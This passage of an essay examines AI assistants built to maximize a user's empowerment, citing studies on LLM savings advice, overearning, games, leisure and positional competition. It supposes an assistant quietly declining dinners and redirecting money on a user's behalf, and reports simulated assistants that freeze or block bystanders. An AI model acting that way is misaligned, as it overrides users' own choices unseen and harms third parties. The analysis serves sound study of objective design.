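If the assistant counts only jobs, the general degree ranks first. Adding income puts medicine first, and adding free time puts the general degree first again. Furniture making ranks first only if the assistant also counts the tables and chairs he could build. The assistant could reasonably count a doctor's effects on thousands of patients too, which might put medicine back in first place. The definition of empowerment doesn't specify which of these to count.

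The ranking also depends on the discount factor. Suppose he has 6 bits a year while he trains, for 11 years in medicine or 4 years for the general degree, and then has the scores in the second row permanently. With a yearly discount factor of 0.99, medicine totals 1,137 bits and the general degree 1,080. At 0.95, the general degree is ahead, with 201 bits to medicine's 188, because the doctor's extra options arrive so late.

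In practice, the count would also depend on the assistant's data. Bank balances, job titles and exam results are much easier to record than skill at a workbench, so an assistant that learned from such records would probably favor money and credentials even more than a complete count would. Of the three goals, wealth is the one it would most predictably favor, since money raises the score in almost any count that includes things people can buy.

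If he would be happiest making furniture, the assistant recommends it only when the designer has happened to count furniture.

### People already earn more than they use

An assistant that pushed people toward money would be pushing people who may already lean that way. John Maynard Keynes complained of this tendency in his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*. He distinguished the "love of money as a possession" from the love of money as a means to enjoying life, and expected a richer society to regard the first as a kind of illness. He also described a "purposive" man who loves his cat's kittens rather than his cat, and in truth only the kittens' kittens, and so on forever. Keynes still thought accumulation had served a purpose, and he expected the world to need it for about another century, until it had solved scarcity.

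Psychologists have since produced both habits in the laboratory. In *Medium Maximization*, Hsee and colleagues (2003) studied what happens when people work for a "medium", such as points or money, that has no value except in exchange. In one experiment (summarized in AcaWiki's *Medium maximization*), students could work six minutes for a gallon of vanilla ice cream or seven minutes for a gallon of pistachio. Other students had the same choice but earned points to exchange for the ice cream, with six minutes earning 60 points for the vanilla and seven minutes earning 100 for the pistachio. The points made the longer task more attractive, although the work and the ice cream were the same.

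Hsee and colleagues attribute such effects to illusions that a medium creates. The medium can make an option look better than it is, as the jump from 60 to 100 points does. It can make an uncertain reward look certain, because the points themselves are sure to arrive. It can hide diminishing returns, since the hundredth point looks as good as the first even when it brings less enjoyment. Spiller and Ariely (2020) cite this work as evidence that a medium draws people's attention away from what they will finally consume.

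Empowerment, as defined in 2005, resembles a medium because an option adds the same number of bits whether or not the person ever uses it.

In *Overearning* (2013), Hsee, Zhang and colleagues then tested whether people earn too much. Workers may have good reasons to keep earning, such as emergencies, retirement or children, so the experiment removed these reasons. For five minutes, each participant could relax to piano music or press a key that interrupted it with the noise of sawing wood. Participants earned a chocolate by hearing the noise enough times. In the next five minutes, they could eat what they had earned, but they knew beforehand that they could not take any home.

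*Why You're Working Too Hard* (Chicago Booth Review, 2013) describes an experiment in which participants listened to noises to earn chocolates. Those who needed 120 noises per chocolate earned 2.5. Those who needed only 20 earned an average of 10.7 but ate 4.3, so about 60 percent of their work went into chocolates they left behind. The researchers call this mindless accumulation, because people seemed to work until they were tired instead of stopping when they had enough.

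In another version, some participants could earn at most 12 chocolates, while others could keep earning. Those with the limit listened to less noise and rated themselves happier, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness*. This counts against the idea that people simply enjoyed the work.

An assistant that counted options would have urged these participants to get more chocolates. Someone with 4 chocolates can eat any number from 0 to 4, which gives 5 outcomes, or 2.32 bits. With 10 chocolates she has 11 outcomes, or 3.46 bits, even if she never wants more than 4.

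In a further experiment, participants earned jokes and had to view all of them within three minutes, so those who earned many had too little time to enjoy them. The best number was about 6.6. Participants who started straight away earned 11.3 jokes on average, while those who were first asked how many they wanted earned 6.9 and ended up happier. A goal-agnostic assistant would not use the answer to that question.

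Independent replications of the two papers are hard to find, so the size of these effects outside the original experiments is uncertain. Listening to sawing noises for five minutes is also very different from having a career. Hsee told Chicago Booth Review that the team was raising the possibility that the result applies to real life and had not shown that it does.

### What current language models recommend

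The language models in the following studies were not trained to maximize empowerment. The studies show the advice such an assistant might start from, but they cannot show what the new objective would add.

The most detailed evidence is about saving. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked about 950 American adults to write requests for advice on spending and investing. They put these requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on behalf of simulated people, updated each person's age, income and savings every year, and assumed that everyone followed the advice for life. Nearly all the simulated people had more than $10,000 by age 30, and they typically retired with over $1 million. More than a fifth of the real respondents in every age group had less than $10,000, so the advice to save was sound for many of them.

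The researchers then asked how patient a person would have to be to choose these savings unprompted. In a standard economic model, the best-fitting yearly discount factor was 1.034. A factor above 1 means later years count more than the present one. At 1.034, enjoyment thirty years away counts about 2.7 times as much as the same enjoyment today. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, gave similar results.

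This looks like accumulation bias, but there are other explanations. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that the model may set high targets because people tend to fall short of them. Some of the apparent patience also comes from how people ask. The figure fell to 0.99 when the researchers replaced people's own requests with a structured prompt that gave full financial details and asked for professional life-cycle planning.

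The advice also included spending on enjoyment when someone asked for it. One 25-year-old respondent wanted to go out more without sacrificing savings and said they struggled to justify spending. For a simulated 26-year-old with the same request, GPT-5.2 recommended putting $300 to $600 a month into a separate "FUN" account, to spend or to save up for a bigger experience. Converted into dollars, the full advice still put about 29 percent of after-tax income into savings.

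Models look less patient when they choose between sums of money. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) had 16 models choose for a user between $100 now and a larger amount one month to five years later. The choices implied yearly interest rates from 3.8 percent for GPT-5 mini to 11.4 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At these rates, GPT-5 mini would wait a year for about $4 extra, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for $11 or $12. The rates may partly reflect what $100 could earn in a bank, so they do not contradict the savings study, but they show that a model's patience on one task is a poor predictor of its patience on another.

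A few words in a prompt can also change how patient an assistant is. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when the prompt stressed the future. The models adjusted only partly to the user's identity or location. A company could therefore make an assistant more patient for all users at once without retraining it.

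The evidence on careers points toward growth more than wealth. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave three models 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit advice forums, 1,760 of them about careers, and made the models pick one of two options for each. On the career dilemmas, all three favored exploration and growth over benevolence and connection. Across all the forums, the models favored connection least often.

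Such a model might well advise a young man to take a job in another city rather than stay near his friends. But the growth category includes novelty and autonomy, so the model could also favor a year at sea over another year of saving. The method has GPT-4o assign each option a single value, although most real options involve several. The results are therefore weak evidence of a preference for building options.

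Models give more specific advice when people ask what to study. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for lists of five recommendations. AI appeared in nearly every list of things to study and in 61 percent of the career lists. No correct rate exists for such recommendations, so the researchers also compared the models' salary estimates with American government records. The models overestimated pay by 11 percent for AI jobs and by 3.5 percent for closely matched non-AI jobs. Changing only the job title to an AI-related one raised the estimate by about 10 percent.

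An error like this would matter more in an assistant that maximizes options. If it overestimated how much money an AI degree brings, it would steer people toward the degree, even if its objective were otherwise good.

Some advice from current models runs counter to the prediction. *Where Should I Study?*, a 2025 evaluation of university recommendations, found that models suggested prestigious universities to applicants described as high-class and much less prestigious ones to applicants described as low-class. For Mistral, the reputation score fell by 41 percent. Scholarships might have made the better-known universities affordable. An assistant that maximized options would have a reason to mention those scholarships, so here the objective could improve on current advice.

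### Advice, defaults and acting on a person's behalf

How strongly an assistant steers people depends on how much it leaves for them to do, and people who receive advice still have to act on it. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension portfolios, separately examines whether people revise their plans after a recommendation, whether they move toward it, and how much of the suggested change they make. The effect shrinks at every stage. If half of users responded to advice to save another 10 percent of income by making half the suggested change, and the rest changed nothing, saving would rise by an average of 2.5 percent of income.

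A default takes effect when the person does nothing. For example, an assistant could move a fifth of every paycheck into savings unless the user changed the setting. Defaults like this work well in pension plans, which far more workers join when they have to opt out than when they have to sign up. An assistant maximizing the 2005 measure of empowerment would have no reason to avoid such a default. The user can still choose any setting, so the default removes no bits of empowerment, and the savings add some.

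A setting that the user never adjusts does not count toward effective empowerment, so the assistant has some reason to ask her to choose for herself. However, larger savings might still increase her influence later.

An assistant that acts on a person's behalf can make decisions she never notices. If it controlled her accounts, it could pick the cheaper flight, decline the dinner and invest the difference, and she might see only a growing balance. A count of her options would not fall as long as she could overrule the assistant at any time. But she would first have to notice the pattern, and each choice would look sensible by itself.

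Fish and colleagues provide some evidence about this route, because their models were choosing for a user. Giving the user any of 36 names made no significant difference to the results of the six models they tested this way, while the choice of model explained 98 percent of the variation. Two people with the same assistant would therefore tend to get the same degree of patience, however patient they were themselves. When the prompt instead gave the interest rate the user wanted applied, nearly all the models' choices matched it. That instruction works because it gives the model information about what the user wants, which a goal-agnostic assistant would ignore.

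## What becomes of leisure and play when only options are counted?

When an assistant declines a dinner on someone's behalf, she usually has the same choices the next day as she would have had after going. Most leisure leaves later choices unchanged in this way. Suppose the woman who wants a year at sea spends a free Saturday afternoon playing rummy with a friend. At six o'clock she can do anything she could have done after four hours of doing nothing. If she has 1,024 options, her empowerment is 10 bits either way, so the game adds nothing to her score.

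The result gets worse once the assistant counts her time. Suppose she has ten free afternoons left this season and could use each in any of four ways. The ten choices are independent, so together they are worth 20 bits, and the nine that remain after Saturday are worth 18. She loses those 2 bits however she spends Saturday afternoon. But if she spent it studying a language, she might gain 0.05 bits in every later month. At a monthly discount factor of 0.99, that adds up to 0.05 × 99 = 4.95 bits. Studying would therefore give her a net gain of 2.95 bits, while rummy would leave her with a net loss of 2 bits.

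The game scores slightly higher on effective empowerment, because each card the friends play affects what happens next in the game. Once they put the deck away, their choices have almost no further effect, so an assistant that looks months ahead would count very little influence.

The afternoon would score higher on either measure if it strengthened a useful friendship or taught her to judge odds, but, as with the beach trip, the enjoyment itself would add nothing.

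### Complete at every moment

Aristotle described something close to this gap in book Theta of the *Metaphysics*. He contrasted movements, such as building a house or losing weight, with activities, such as seeing, thinking and living well. His test uses verb tenses. A man who is building a house has not yet built it, and once he has built it he is no longer building, but a man who is seeing something has already seen it. A movement is incomplete until it reaches its end and stops, while an activity is complete at every moment and need not stop.

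When two friends play cards for an afternoon, winning a hand is a movement, meaning an action that is complete only when it reaches its end. Their time together is different, because after five minutes they have already spent time together, and they go on doing so. An empowerment score suits movements better, because a movement such as building a house leaves a result that can change what a person is able to do.

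The philosopher Kieran Setiya uses a similar distinction in *The Midlife Crisis* (2014), with two terms borrowed from linguistics. "Telic" activities, such as getting married or earning a raise, aim at a final state, while "atelic" activities have no endpoint. His examples of atelic activities, in MIT News' *How philosophy can solve your midlife crisis*, include reading, walking, parenting and spending time with friends. Aristotle put walking among the movements, presumably because he was thinking of walking to a destination. Walking can be telic or atelic, depending on whether the person is going home or out for a stroll.

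Setiya thinks that a life of telic activities can feel empty even when they all succeed. In an essay that Brewminate reposted, he argues that a person who pursues a goal is trying to end the pursuit. What she wants is in the future until she succeeds, and in the past afterward. If the pursuit was giving her life meaning, success takes that meaning away, and she has to find another project. A review of his later book, *Midlife*, quotes an example from academic life. The first publication and the first lecture were exciting, but now each finished paper leads only to another paper, and each class of students to another class.

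Arthur Schopenhauer thought nobody could escape this condition. Setiya's answer is to care more about atelic activities, which a person cannot use up. She may not have to change what she does. The blog post *The Meaning of Life; or, How to Avoid the Midlife Crisis* quotes his advice to take on a shared project in order to spend time with friends, rather than the other way round.

An assistant that maximizes empowerment would keep a person supplied with projects, since there is always another certificate or savings target that adds some bits of empowerment. If Setiya is right, more projects would not help her, because the trouble lies in how she values them and not in a shortage of them. But his diagnosis rests on argument and personal experience, and plenty of people seem to finish one project after another happily. Completing a project also doesn't always end the good it does, since people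 can live for decades in houses they built themselves.

### Games need their obstacles

The philosopher Bernard Suits defined games in a way that makes their conflict with an empowerment objective unusually easy to test. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he called playing a game "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Players pursue a goal they could describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. The rules forbid the easiest ways of achieving it, such as carrying the ball there by hand. Players accept these rules because without them there would be no game.

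The rules of a game remove options on purpose, and an assistant that restores them spoils the game. In a chess program, White has 20 legal first moves, or about 4.3 bits. Suppose an assistant changed the program so that White could put any of her 16 pieces on any of the 32 empty squares. She could no longer play chess, but she could produce 512 different positions, or 9 bits, which would more than double her empowerment score for that move.

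On a wooden board, however, a player can already put her pieces wherever she likes, so the assistant would gain nothing by relaxing the rules. The danger is greatest where software or terrain enforces the obstacle. Suits also held that a player who breaks the rules cannot really win, because winning means reaching the goal within them. An assistant that counted "having won at chess" as a separate outcome would therefore have a reason to keep the rules, but a weak one, because a fair win would be one outcome among more than 500 and the assistant would give it up for any two new ones.

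Having a shortcut available often does no harm, since many people solve crosswords with the answers at the back of the book. The game is worse when the assistant takes the shortcut for them. The method behind Ellis and colleagues' coding assistant writes whatever text is predictable. It would fill in much of an easy crossword, because a language model could predict most of the letters from the clues.

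*I'm the leader and I'm going to save the world* (Vornhagen, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) collects players' accounts of games that made them feel powerful or powerless. Feeling powerless was often unpleasant, but some players valued it for what it added to the story, and others described heroic victories after long periods of failure. The study covers how powerful players felt, not empowerment measured in bits, but an assistant that kept its user's options high throughout would have removed the failures that made those victories heroic.

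The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi studied what play feels like. In the 1970s he interviewed rock climbers, chess players, dancers and surgeons about why they worked so hard at things that often brought them little money or fame. Many described complete absorption in the activity, which he called "flow". It tends to occur when a task has clear goals, gives quick feedback and is about as hard as the person can manage. He called such experience "autotelic", from the Greek words for "self" and "goal", because people seek it for its own sake.

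Csikszentmihalyi wrote that trading stocks to make money is not autotelic (done for its own sake), but trading to test one's skill at predicting the market is, even if the profits are identical. The two traders would have the same bank balance and the same empowerment score, although only one was playing.

### Is fun a sign of growing power?

The rummy example misrepresents an assistant that looks far enough ahead. Play builds skill, and children learn a great deal from stacking blocks and knocking them over. Rest restores people's capacity to work, so an assistant planning a nursing student's month would have good reason to schedule days off.

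Cannell holds that curiosity, social status and fun all derive from empowerment, and that video games succeed because they exaggerate its appeal. If he is right, fun is a sign that a person's power is growing, and an assistant that maximizes her power will usually give her fun as well.

The best-known test of this idea used the online game Little Alchemy 2, which has no points or prizes. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine elements two at a time to discover up to 720 elements. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analyzed about 4.7 million attempts by 29,493 players and scored each element by how many others it could lead to. "Human" leads to 83 and "alien" to only one, so making a human is far more empowering within the game.

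Players favored combinations that were likely to produce empowering elements. In a statistical model of their choices, empowerment had a weight of 0.38, compared with 0.22 for a preference for seldom-used elements. Players were also more likely to keep playing after finding an empowering element.

Part of this effect comes from people wanting their combinations to work, since a failed combination adds no empowerment. Brändle and colleagues checked this by comparing successful choices only with other successful ones, and failures only with failures. The weight on empowerment was then 0.08, and 0.12 in a second kind of check. Both were statistically clear, as even small effects are with millions of attempts.

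The effect also depended on players' knowledge of the world. In a paid experiment, 97 people played a simplified version with familiar elements, and 98 played one with scrambled pictures and nonsense names. The first group favored empowering elements and made 466 attempts on average. The second group showed no such preference and averaged 159 attempts.

These results support Cannell's claim that the growth of options attracts people. But those options exist only inside the game. The 83 things a player could make from a human add nothing to what she can do after she closes the browser. A designer could include the game in the assistant's model, but this would bring back the problem with finishing. Nine players found all 720 elements. After that, no combination adds to the collection, so an assistant that counted only possible discoveries would give the completed game zero bits.

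Later studies give a more mixed picture. In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) let 26 children and 24 adults play for up to 20 minutes, without a set goal or score, in a simple world where they could gather materials and make tools. In both groups, players who achieved more also had higher empowerment. But the researchers calculated empowerment from what each player had tried, and treated anything untried as beyond the player's control, so players who explored more would tend to have higher empowerment even if something other than power motivated them. Lidayan and colleagues also caution that the groups were small. They cite earlier experiments by Melnikoff and colleagues that link empowerment to flow, and these experiments support Cannell more directly.

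*Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) found that children and adults chose the most empowering machine less often for play than for work. The study showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three machines for making stars. One always made the same size, one made random sizes, and one made whatever size the user selected, which made it the most empowering. When asked which machine to keep for work, 75 percent of adults and 49 percent of children chose the most empowering one. For play, the figures fell to 59 and 31 percent, and the children's choices were spread about evenly over the three machines. If fun depended only on empowerment, the preference should have been at least as strong for play.

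Brändle, Wu and Schulz (2025), in *Leveling up fun*, studied nearly 1.8 million player votes on levels of three video games. Players generally liked levels of intermediate difficulty best, which fits the idea that people enjoy learning, since very easy and very hard levels teach little. But people can also enjoy an easy win that teaches them nothing. In the platform game Super Mario Maker, players also liked very easy levels and levels about as hard as they had expected. In a further experiment, people stayed longer with tasks that gave more points.

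Psychologists who study motivation often attribute such enjoyment to a need for competence. Deterding, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2026) found that the main texts of one influential theory include three different experiences in their definitions of that need, which are noticing that one is having an effect, that one is performing well, and that one's abilities are growing. These need not occur together. A pianist who plays a piece she mastered years ago performs well without getting any better, and a baby shaking a rattle has an effect without performing a task. Only growth in ability clearly matches Cannell's account of fun. Yet Deterding and colleagues found just one question about learning new skills in the common questionnaires they examined, so a link between scores on them and enjoyment is weak evidence that fun signals growing power.

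### Where a taste comes from and what it is worth

Cannell may be right that people enjoy play because playful ancestors became more capable. That would explain why people enjoy play, but it would not show that they value it for the capability it brings. Similarly, people like sweet things because sugar gave their ancestors energy, but someone who orders a chocolate cake wants the cake and would not accept the same energy through a drip.

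A commenter on Cannell's post made a similar objection, that people and animals do things for fun long before they could know it will make them more powerful, and that people want fun as an end in itself. Cannell replied that empowerment is too complex for a brain to calculate, so brains evolved approximations to it, including curiosity and fun.

That reply helps to explain the origin of fun, but it makes matters worse for the assistant. If fun only approximates empowerment, the two will sometimes differ, and an assistant that calculates empowerment more accurately will then favor empowerment. A woman of eighty who plays bridge every Thursday may have stopped improving long ago. If the worth of the game lay in the power it signals, she should lose interest on learning that it no longer adds any, but she would probably keep playing.

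Even if knowing where a taste came from should make people trust it less, that is no reason to value empowerment over a game of bridge, because evolution presumably supplied the desire for power too.

### How much leisure does a person need?

The size of the loss depends on how much leisure contributes to people's lives. In *Leisure Engagement and Subjective Well-Being*, Kuykendall, Tay and Ng (2015) combined the results of earlier studies and found a correlation of about 0.26 between the two, which means that leisure engagement is associated with about 7 percent of the variation in well-being. Some of this correlation may arise because happy and healthy people find it easier to go out and do things.

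More free time is not always better. Sharif, Mogilner and Hershfield (2021), in *Having Too Little or Too Much Time Is Linked to Lower Subjective Well-Being*, analyzed a survey of how more than 21,000 Americans had spent the previous day. Well-being rose with free time up to about two hours, leveled off, and declined after about five. In an experiment, the researchers asked people to imagine having 15 minutes, three and a half hours or seven hours of free time every day for at least six months. People expected to be less happy with 15 minutes or seven hours than with three and a half hours. They expected to feel stressed with too little time and unproductive with too much.

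This partly supports the assistant. If it persuaded someone with six idle hours a day to take a course, she might well be happier. In a further experiment, a large amount of free time seemed no worse than a moderate amount when people imagined spending it on things they considered productive, such as hobbies and exercise. An empowerment score would also tend to favor these kinds of leisure. But participants only imagined this free time, and the survey cannot establish cause, since illness or unemployment can give people long empty days and also make them unhappy.

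The evidence supports the assistant less when the person is busy. The nursing student with two free hours a day probably needs both. An assistant maximizing her options would protect rest only when it added at least as much to her later capacity as working would, and that could be less than two hours. People also work to earn more than they can use without any encouragement, as the overearning experiments with chocolates found.

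Replacing leisure with work would not remove every experience that is rewarding in itself. Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre (1989), in *Optimal Experience in Work and Leisure*, signaled 78 workers at random moments for a week and asked what they were doing and how it felt. Most moments of high challenge and high skill, the conditions for flow, came at work, yet people were less motivated there than in their free time. An assistant that moved someone from the sofa to an absorbing job might improve her afternoon, even if she would rather have stayed on the sofa.

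An assistant could also reduce people's enjoyment of the leisure it leaves alone. *Viewing leisure as wasteful undermines enjoyment* (Tonietto, Malkoc and colleagues, 2021) reports that people who regard leisure as a waste of time enjoy it less. In one of its studies, people described how they had spent Halloween. Those who thought leisure wasteful got less enjoyment from activities they did just for fun, such as parties, but not from activities that also served a purpose, such as taking their children trick-or-treating. Nobody appears to have tested whether an assistant can teach people this attitude. A first test could use an assistant that describes each game of rummy as 4.95 bits of lost study.

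## What happens when many people's assistants each build up their own user's options?

On her assistant's advice, a nursing student gives up her card games to study for a specialist certificate, which she expects to lead to a better job. If every other nurse on the ward gets the same advice from an assistant, the certificate is worth much less to her, because the ward has only one senior post to fill.

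The senior post is a positional good, a good whose value to its holder depends on how much of it others have. The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), where he argued that economic growth can give everyone more food and more cars but can't give everyone a secluded house by a lake or a job above most other people's. People compete for such jobs through education, and employers with too many qualified applicants raise their requirements. Hirsch compared this to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better.

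Robert Frank argued in *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985) that people in these contests for rank take money and effort away from things their neighbors don't compare, such as free time and safety at work. He included savings, since neighbors see a new car but not a bank balance. An assistant that urges its user toward credentials and titles, which score well because they open so many jobs, is therefore more likely to intensify these contests than one that gets her to save.

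### A race for one post

Suppose two nurses apply for a post worth 10 points to whoever gets it. An extra certificate costs 3 points, 1 in fees and 2 in lost evenings. If only one nurse has the certificate, she gets the post. If both have it or neither does, each has an even chance, worth 5 points on average. The first number in each cell is the result for Ana, and the second is the result for Beth:

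| | Beth skips the certificate | Beth gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana skips it | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| Ana gets it | 7, 0 | 2, 2 |

Ana scores higher with the certificate whether Beth skips it (7 points to 5) or gets it (2 to 0), so Ana's assistant recommends it either way. Beth's assistant recommends it to her for the same reason. They end up with 2 points each, when they could have had 5 each if neither had gotten it, even though neither assistant was wrong about its own user's interests. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

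An assistant that models only its own user makes things worse, because it expects the certificate to bring her 7 points when it will bring her 2.

Ignoring lost leisure adds another error. The certificate always improves Ana's chances by 5 points, so someone who counted everything she gave up for it would refuse if the total came to more than 5. Suppose the hospital starts to favor a longer course, with the same 1 point in fees but 5 points' worth of lost evenings. Ana and Beth would each give up 6 points, so each would be better off refusing, even if the other accepted. An empowerment score ignores lost enjoyment, as it did with the game of rummy, so the assistant weighs only the 1 point in fees against the gain of 5 and recommends the course. Both nurses then finish with −1, which is worse than never applying.

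Once there are enough applicants, people who count every cost stop joining. Suppose five nurses compete for a post worth 10 points, and the certificate costs 3. Three of them will get the certificate. A fourth would have a one-in-four chance of the post, worth 2.5 points, which is less than the certificate costs. The three spend 9 points in total. Assistants that count only the fees would send all five, who would spend 15.

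### What people compete over

The damage from such races depends on which goods people value for the rank they confer. Sara Solnick and David Hemenway (1998) surveyed faculty, staff and students at the Harvard School of Public Health about this. In one question, respondents chose between earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with the same prices. About half chose the lower income with the higher rank. Respondents cared most about rank for attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least for vacation time.

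The answers are hypothetical and come from an unusual group, but they fit Frank's account. Two extra weeks of vacation are worth about as much to someone whose colleagues have eight weeks as to someone whose colleagues have one. If an assistant gives up some of its user's vacation for more income, that income loses part of its value when others make the same trade, while the vacation would have kept its value.

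South Korea has one of the best-studied races, in which parents pay for evening and weekend classes to get their children ahead of other people's children. *Status Externalities in Education and Low Birth Rates in Korea* (Kim, Tertilt and Yum, 2024) presents an economic model in which parents care how their child's education compares with that of other children. Having fewer children lets them spend more on each. When the researchers removed this concern for rank from the model, the birth rate rose by 28 percent. The size of this simulated effect depends on the model, but it connects the race to having children, a goal that an empowerment objective already tends to undervalue.

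Governments have tried to stop the race by limiting tutoring. South Korea banned most private tutoring in 1980, but many families paid for it secretly, and the Constitutional Court struck the ban down in 2000. Regional authorities later made tutoring academies close earlier in the evening. Choi and Choi (2016) found that the earlier closing times did not significantly reduce the time or money families spent on tutoring, partly because high school students switched to other kinds. China banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects in 2021. Most of the companies closed or changed their business, but some families hired tutors privately, often at higher prices.

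Kim and colleagues found that a tax worked better in their model. A 22 percent tax on education spending, combined with payments to parents, cut that spending by 39 percent and raised births by about 11 percent. A tax raises the price of every kind of education that parents pay for, while a closing time restricts only one kind. Assistants that look for anything that still improves a child's chances would probably find the unrestricted kinds faster than parents do.

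### AI-written job applications

Job applications are the closest example so far of assistants competing with each other. Applicants use writing tools that each help their own user apply for jobs that other people also want, although these tools do not maximize empowerment.

Job seekers are sending 30% more applications than before the pandemic, according to LinkedIn's chief executive (Burleigh, 2026, *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*). On another platform, Simplify, job seekers sent an average of 45 applications a month in May 2025, up from 22 in 2024. Nearly two-thirds used AI for things like résumés, cover letters and interview practice. LinkedIn's chief executive described a "sea of applicants" who look much alike, and employers now use AI to sort them. Scarce job openings also contributed to the increase, since people apply more widely when work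 is hard to find. Applying has become faster, but hiring takes longer, according to Walker (2026), in *The job application got faster. The job search got worse*.

Better evidence comes from Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs and attach a written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured how closely each proposal for a coding job fitted the job description. Before language models were common, a proposal that fitted one standard deviation better improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, on bids of $30 to $250. Writing a well-fitted proposal took effort, and workers who did so were more likely to finish the job. Once anyone could produce one in seconds, employers gave fit much less weight, and it no longer predicted who would finish the job.

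In April 2023, the platform added its own AI writing tool for workers on certain paid plans. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) compares workers who had the tool with workers who did not. Having it raised a worker's chance of hearing back from an employer by about 5 percent, though that estimate is fragile. Across the market, the link between a well-fitted letter and a reply weakened by 52 percent, and it also weakened for letters written without the tool. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring or wages. This is roughly the pattern in the table for Ana and Beth, with a small gain for each user and no extra jobs to share.

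Unlike the certificate, an AI letter costs almost nothing. If the certificate were free, Ana and Beth would have 5 points each whether both got it or neither did. AI letters still do harm because employers lose a way to tell applicants apart. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which written proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Workers as a group were 4 percent worse off, even after counting the time they saved on writing.

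Employers on Freelancer.com also gave more weight to applicants' records on the platform, which newcomers lack. If employers in general look for other evidence when cover letters become easy to write, slow and expensive credentials could become more valuable, and assistants would have more reason to recommend them.

Writing with AI does not always help the people who do it or hurt those who don't. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that language models improved cover letters, especially for weaker applicants, but did not bring more interview invitations, because the improvements were in standard passages that mattered less to recruiters. When recruiters knew that applicants were using the models, they valued good letters written by people more highly. On Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the economist Bo Cowgill argues that AI can hide differences in skill under some conditions and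 make them clearer under others. There is a hint of the second effect in Cui and colleagues' data. Workers who had written better letters before the tool arrived spent longer editing its drafts, and the same worker was more likely to get an offer when they edited more.

### When only one person has an assistant

An assistant can also reduce the options of people who are not competing with its user. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* tested this in simulated five-by-five grids, with a user, a bystander and boxes that block the way. The assistant was trained to help only the user. The researchers then checked whether the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four sets of abilities. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment:

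| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box in the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The empowerment assistant harmed the bystander less often in every row, but the first two differences are small enough to be chance. The difference is largest in the last row. The researchers suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop it. The empowerment assistant's calculation already accounted for the bystander moving randomly, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander.

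Assistants harmed bystanders in several ways. In one layout, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander began behind a box in a corner where the user never needed to go, and the assistant left the box there. These results measure how often bystanders lost empowerment, not how much they lost, so the losses behind a 27 percent rate could all be slight or could include some serious ones.

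The obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximize the sum of both people's empowerment. The researchers tried this on 110 other layouts. The ordinary empowerment assistant had harmed the bystander in 106 of them. With the new assistant, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52 percent of those 106 and did not change significantly in the rest. The bystander also reached more goals, but the user reached fewer. *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), an earlier conference abstract from the same project, had described such extensions as helping one person without harming another. The later result is less encouraging, at least when the assistant gives both people equal weight.

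Only the user has an assistant in these experiments, so they show harm to a bystander but not competition between assistants. The bystander also never learns to respond. A second assistant might free the bystander, or the two assistants might move the same box back and forth for the whole episode.

### Adding up everyone's power

Heitzig and Potham designed their objective for groups from the start. They first compute each person's power $I_h$, in bits, from the goals that person could attain, and then combine the figures:

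$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

The parameter $\xi$ sets how strongly the measure penalizes inequality. With $\xi = 1$, someone with 0 bits adds 1 to the sum, someone with 1 bit adds 0.5 and someone with 2 bits adds 0.25. A smaller sum gives a higher $P$, so each term is best read as a shortfall. The people with the least power have the largest shortfalls, and helping them raises $P$ most.

The formula follows from conditions like those for individual power. The total must not depend on which person has which amount of power. Moving some power from a stronger person to a weaker one must raise the total, as long as the weaker one does not overtake the stronger. For example, two people with 6 bits and 2 bits have a total of 1.9, which rises to 3 if each has 4 bits. Adding a person with unlimited power must not change the total, because the measure is meant to track how much people lack.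 Heitzig and Potham expect their assistant to divide resources equally in most cases.

The formula also protects a person's last choice. Suppose two people have 1 bit each, a single either-or decision. With $\xi = 1$, no gain for one of them can make up for taking away the other's decision. The protection is weaker when more people are involved, because large gains for two others are enough to outweigh the loss. Protecting one person's last bit against the gains of a million others who also start with 1 bit would require $\xi$ to be about 20.

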